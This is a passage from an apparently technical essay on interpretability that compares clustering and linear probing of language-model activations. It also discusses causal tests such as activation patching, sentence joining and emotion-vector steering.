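Naming each of k clusters turns them into a classifier with only k label decisions. With five clusters and five categories, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to choose the names. A linear probe is so much more flexible that it can fit even random labels on a small training set, which makes its accuracy on that set uninformative. The purity of a few large clusters is informative even when measured on the same data used to name them.

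One can calculate by how much naming the clusters might inflate purity. If the cluster centres come from other data and the $n$ items are independent, then with 95% probability the accuracy on new items is lower than the measured purity by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln C+\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For five clusters, five sources and 10,000 sentences, as in Aharoni and Goldberg's study, the formula gives 2.4 percentage points. Their sentences don't quite meet its conditions, because the clusters came from the same sentences and some sentences may share a document, but the order of magnitude is useful. If every item had its own cluster, the formula would give no guarantee.

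High purity with few clusters also supports a stronger claim than high probe accuracy does, because it implies that the category follows some of the largest differences between the vectors. Zhou and Srikumar judge vectors by the accuracy and complexity of the best classifier that the vectors allow. By that standard, it is hard to improve on a few clusters that are each labeled with a category.

The number of label decisions does not include the researcher's other choices. Picking the best of 36 combinations of layer and pooling would raise the possible inflation in the example only from 2.4 to 2.7 points, so the clusters would still classify new sentences about as well as reported. But the result would mean only that the category organises the vectors in at least one of 36 versions, which is a much weaker claim. The lucky start in the constructed case is an extreme example, since its two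 clusters predict $c$ perfectly on new data even though $c$ is the smaller difference.

Making few decisions also does not prevent a researcher from mistaking one category for another that correlates with it. If $s$ and $c$ agreed for 80% of the vectors, two clusters that matched $s$ would have a purity of 0.80 and an ARI of 0.36 on $c$. The researcher might then conclude that the vectors are organised by $c$ when they are organised by $s$. Probing carries the same risk when the probe's training data contain the correlation.

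### What a failed clustering leaves open

When the clusters don't match a category, a probe may still decode it easily. This happened with the emotion labels and in the upper layers of BERT, where Gupta and colleagues' probe stayed accurate on parts of speech while their clusters became worse. A mismatch is evidence against the claim that the category forms the main groups at that k, with that algorithm and scaling, but only weak evidence that the vectors don't contain the category.

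Suppose, for illustration, that clusters match 40% of the categories that a probe can decode and 2% of those that it cannot. A match then multiplies the odds that a category is decodable by 20. A failure to match multiplies them by about 0.6 (0.60/0.98), which would lower a probability of 50% only to 38%. The figures will differ between studies, but a match will be much more informative than a failure as long as many decodable categories do not form clusters and few undecodable ones do.

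A researcher can make a failure more informative by increasing k. In the constructed case, only one difference was larger than $c$, and four clusters were enough to reveal both. If ten independent two-way differences were each much larger than $c$, k-means might need around 2¹¹ = 2,048 clusters before every cluster had a single value of $c$. NMI would then be only 2 × 1/(1 + 11) = 0.17 despite perfect purity. The researcher would also have to name 2,048 clusters, so clustering would no longer have the advantage of needing few label decisions. A linear probe on 768 numbers has only 769 parameters to fit, and testing one on new items would be a simpler way to check whether the category is there.

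## Experiments that change the input or the activations

Neither probes nor clusters can show that a model uses a category, as the constructed case with vectors $(3s, c)$ illustrates. Suppose the model's output depends only on $c$. Moving a vector from (3, 1) to (3, −1) changes the output, although k-means with two clusters keeps it in the same cluster. Moving it from (3, 1) to (−3, 1) puts it in the other cluster but doesn't change the output. A linear probe can read both $s$ and $c$ almost without error, so its accuracy doesn't show which one the output depends on.

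To find out what moves the vectors, a researcher has to change the text and observe the effect. Testing how the vectors affect the model's output requires keeping the text the same and changing the vectors inside the running model, known as its activations.

### Joining two sentences

Coenen and colleagues changed the text, working with 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in two senses, such as "He thereupon went to London" and "He went prone on his stomach". They divided the cosine similarity between the word's BERT-base vector and the centroid of its own sense by the vector's similarity to the centroid of the sense in the other sentence. A ratio above 1 means the vector is closer to its own sense.

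They joined the two sentences of each pair with "and" and measured the ratio again. They also repeated the measurement after applying their learned linear map for word sense. These are the results for the last layer:

| Measure | Separate sentences | Joined sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Closer to the opposing centroid | 2.43% | 8.23% |
| Average ratio after the learned map | 1.88 | 1.58 |
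| Closer to the opposing centroid after the learned map | 2.27% | 7.31% |

The ratio fell at every layer. Joining a random sentence left it unchanged, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The ratio's margin above 1 shrank by about a third with or without the learned map. The map should have filtered out unrelated detail, so the added sentence seems to affect the directions that distinguish the senses.

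But the random sentences presumably did not repeat the word, so BERT may have mixed the two occurrences of "went" because they are the same word. Joining sentences that use the word in the same sense, or replacing the second "went" with "lay", would test this. The error rate of 2.43% is also probably too low, since each centroid seems to include the sentence being tested. The random-sentence control has the same bias, so the bias doesn't explain the drop.

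The experiment shows that context changes a word's vector even when the context is irrelevant to the word's meaning. A neighboring clause can therefore put an occurrence in the wrong cluster. Coenen and colleagues measured only the vectors, so we don't know whether BERT's predictions also changed.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher might compare the openings "The dog bark" and "The tree bark". A decoder has already processed "dog" or "tree" when it reaches "bark", so the vectors for "bark" can differ. The researcher runs the model on "The tree bark" and saves the vector at "bark" after, say, layer 10. Then they run it on "The dog bark", replace the vector at the same word and layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue. If the model now predicts what it would predict after "The tree bark", the saved vector contains information that determines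 the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, either the vector doesn't yet contain this information or later layers don't use it.

Scott and colleagues swapped vectors in both directions at every layer of GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used 66 to 86 pairs of homonyms per model, plus 25 to 36 pairs for words such as "mouse" that have gained a related modern meaning. The table shows what share of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector, for homonyms:

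| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The early values may not reflect any effect of the swap. Scott and colleagues selected pairs whose top ten tokens overlapped by less than 0.4, so an overlap of 0.3 could have existed before the swap.

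The late-layer result, which they emphasise, is close to guaranteed. A decoder computes the next token from the last-layer vector at the current position, so swapping that vector must swap the prediction, whatever the vector encodes. This assumes that they read the predictions at the ambiguous word itself, as the pattern suggests, because a late swap has few layers left to affect later words. The middle-layer result is more informative because about 70% to 80% of the top predictions matched the other sentence, even though the remaining layers could still attend to the original context.

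A swap also transfers every other difference between the two vectors, including topic, grammar and predictions about particular next words. To test word sense more specifically, a researcher could move the vector only along the line between two sense centroids and compare the result with the effect of an equally long step in another direction.

### Distance and prediction across layers

In a separate experiment with richer sentences, Scott and colleagues measured how far apart the two vectors for an ambiguous word were. These are cosine distances for homonyms, given as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models:

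| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two senses only partly converge again by the final layers, although Marques and colleagues summarise the finding as convergence. In GPT-2 the late distance is still more than twice the early one, and in Qwen the distance rises again in the last layer, to 0.50.

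Predictions followed a different pattern across layers. Scott and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector as if it came from the last layer. They measured how much the two predicted probability distributions differed using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In GPT-2, it rose from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers. The divergence was also greatest in late layers in the other two models.

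Some of this rise may reflect growing confidence. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the model gives the first word a probability of 60% in one sentence and 40% in the other. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.08. Multiplying the model's scores for both words by about 11 in each sentence changes the probabilities to 99% and 1% and raises the divergence to 4.5, but the cosine distance between the two sets of scores stays the same.

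When Scott and colleagues set the activations of one Llama layer to zero, the distance between homonym meanings in later layers fell by only 4% to 14% on average, while the divergence between predictions fell by 95% to 100%. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally processes, so the drop in divergence may reflect general damage to the model.

As a control, they compared occurrences of the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama these distances were only 0.11 to 0.22, so word order cannot explain the homonym distances. Differences in topic could still explain them, because the reordered sentences share all their words and the homonym sentences share few. Some homonym pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", differ only after the ambiguous word, the same flaw as in the earlier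 "bank" example. These pairs lower the average distance but can't produce its rise and fall.

These results support the earlier warning against clustering only a decoder's last layer. However, the greater distance between senses in the middle layers doesn't guarantee better clusters there, because two sentences that use the river sense may also be furthest apart in those layers. We can't test this with only one sentence per sense. A clustering study should therefore report every layer or choose a middle layer in advance.

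The warning applies less clearly to encoders. Coenen and colleagues' nearest-centroid classifier became more accurate with every layer of BERT-base. Scott and colleagues also caution that they studied single-token vectors, while many applications average vectors over a sentence or document.

### Replacing an activation with a cluster centre

The informal online experiment with decoys, described earlier, also tested whether cluster centres affect the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The author replaced the layer-20 activation at the last token of a prompt with a vector that pointed towards a chosen centre and was as far from the dataset mean as the original.

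Without the replacement, the model continued a prompt ending in "import java" with a standard Java package. When the replacement was the centre of a cluster made up mostly of the token "org" in Java import statements, the model continued with packages whose names begin with "org". In the other published example, a sentence was cut off after "was", and the inserted centre came from a cluster of sentence-final full stops. The model then produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

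A useful control would be a random point at the same distance from both the original activation and the mean. Let $\hat{x}$ be the direction of the original activation from the mean, $r$ its distance from the mean, and $\theta$ the angle between it and the replacement. If $u$ is a random direction perpendicular to $\hat{x}$, the control point, measured from the mean, is

$$x'=r(\cos\theta\,\hat{x}+\sin\theta\,u).$$

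Such a point might disrupt the Java continuation or have little effect, but it would be very unlikely to produce "org" packages. Getting "org" packages is therefore good evidence that the direction matters, though two examples don't show how often the method works. Inserting a randomly chosen centre from another cluster should produce a continuation typical of that cluster. If many centres produced "org" packages instead, the prompt would explain the result better than the cluster does.

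Neither control would show that clustering was necessary, because the vector from a single occurrence of "org" might have had the same effect, as in ordinary activation patching. Both clusters consist largely of one token, so the examples show that the model treats the last token as "org" or a full stop, but not that it uses a broader category. A test of a category such as "noun" would use the centre of a cluster with many different nouns and check whether the continuation fits a noun in general.

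### Emotion vectors

The strongest causal evidence in this area comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), which did not derive its vectors from clusters. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions that vary strongly in emotionally neutral text. The resulting emotion vectors depend on labels, much like the sense centroids of Coenen and colleagues.

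To test whether these vectors affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Then they steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, the increase would multiply an activity's odds of being chosen over one whose rating hadn't changed by about 3.4, and the decrease would divide those odds by about 5.7.

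The experiment used 35 emotion vectors for steering. Before steering, some vectors were more active on activities that the model preferred, and others on activities that it avoided. The strength of this relation predicted the effect of steering, with a correlation of 0.85. General disruption would not raise some ratings and lower others in this pattern. Adding a vector shows that it can change the output, but testing whether the model depends on it would require removing it from normal processing.

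The steering results matter more because simpler vectors can reproduce much of the decoding evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same protocol to new stories, using averaged static word vectors. These vectors were enough to decode emotions on new topics, even when the stories were not allowed to name the emotion, and the vectors of the emotion words alone reproduced most of the result. Decoding can therefore succeed by using the vocabulary that accompanies an emotion. This baseline cannot test the effects of steering or explain cases in which the wording barely changes. For example, when Sofroniew and colleagues raised the Tylenol dose in a message from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in late layers.

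Sofroniew and colleagues also found a case where a probe's accuracy was misleading. They trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion whether or not the speaker expressed it. It chose the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect it learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

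K-means with ten clusters, applied to the 171 emotion vectors, grouped joy with excitement and sadness with grief. But each vector is an average over 1,200 stories. If the stories varied independently, the spread of these averages would be about 35 times smaller than that of individual stories, so emotions could have well-separated averages even if their individual stories overlapped heavily. The result is therefore compatible with the weak clusters that Iyer and colleagues found for single comments.

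Together, the two studies suggest that a category can affect a model's output without forming clean clusters, but they don't establish this, because Iyer and colleagues studied other models and did not intervene on the activations. Clustering Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for the individual stories, at the layers where steering works, would test it directly.
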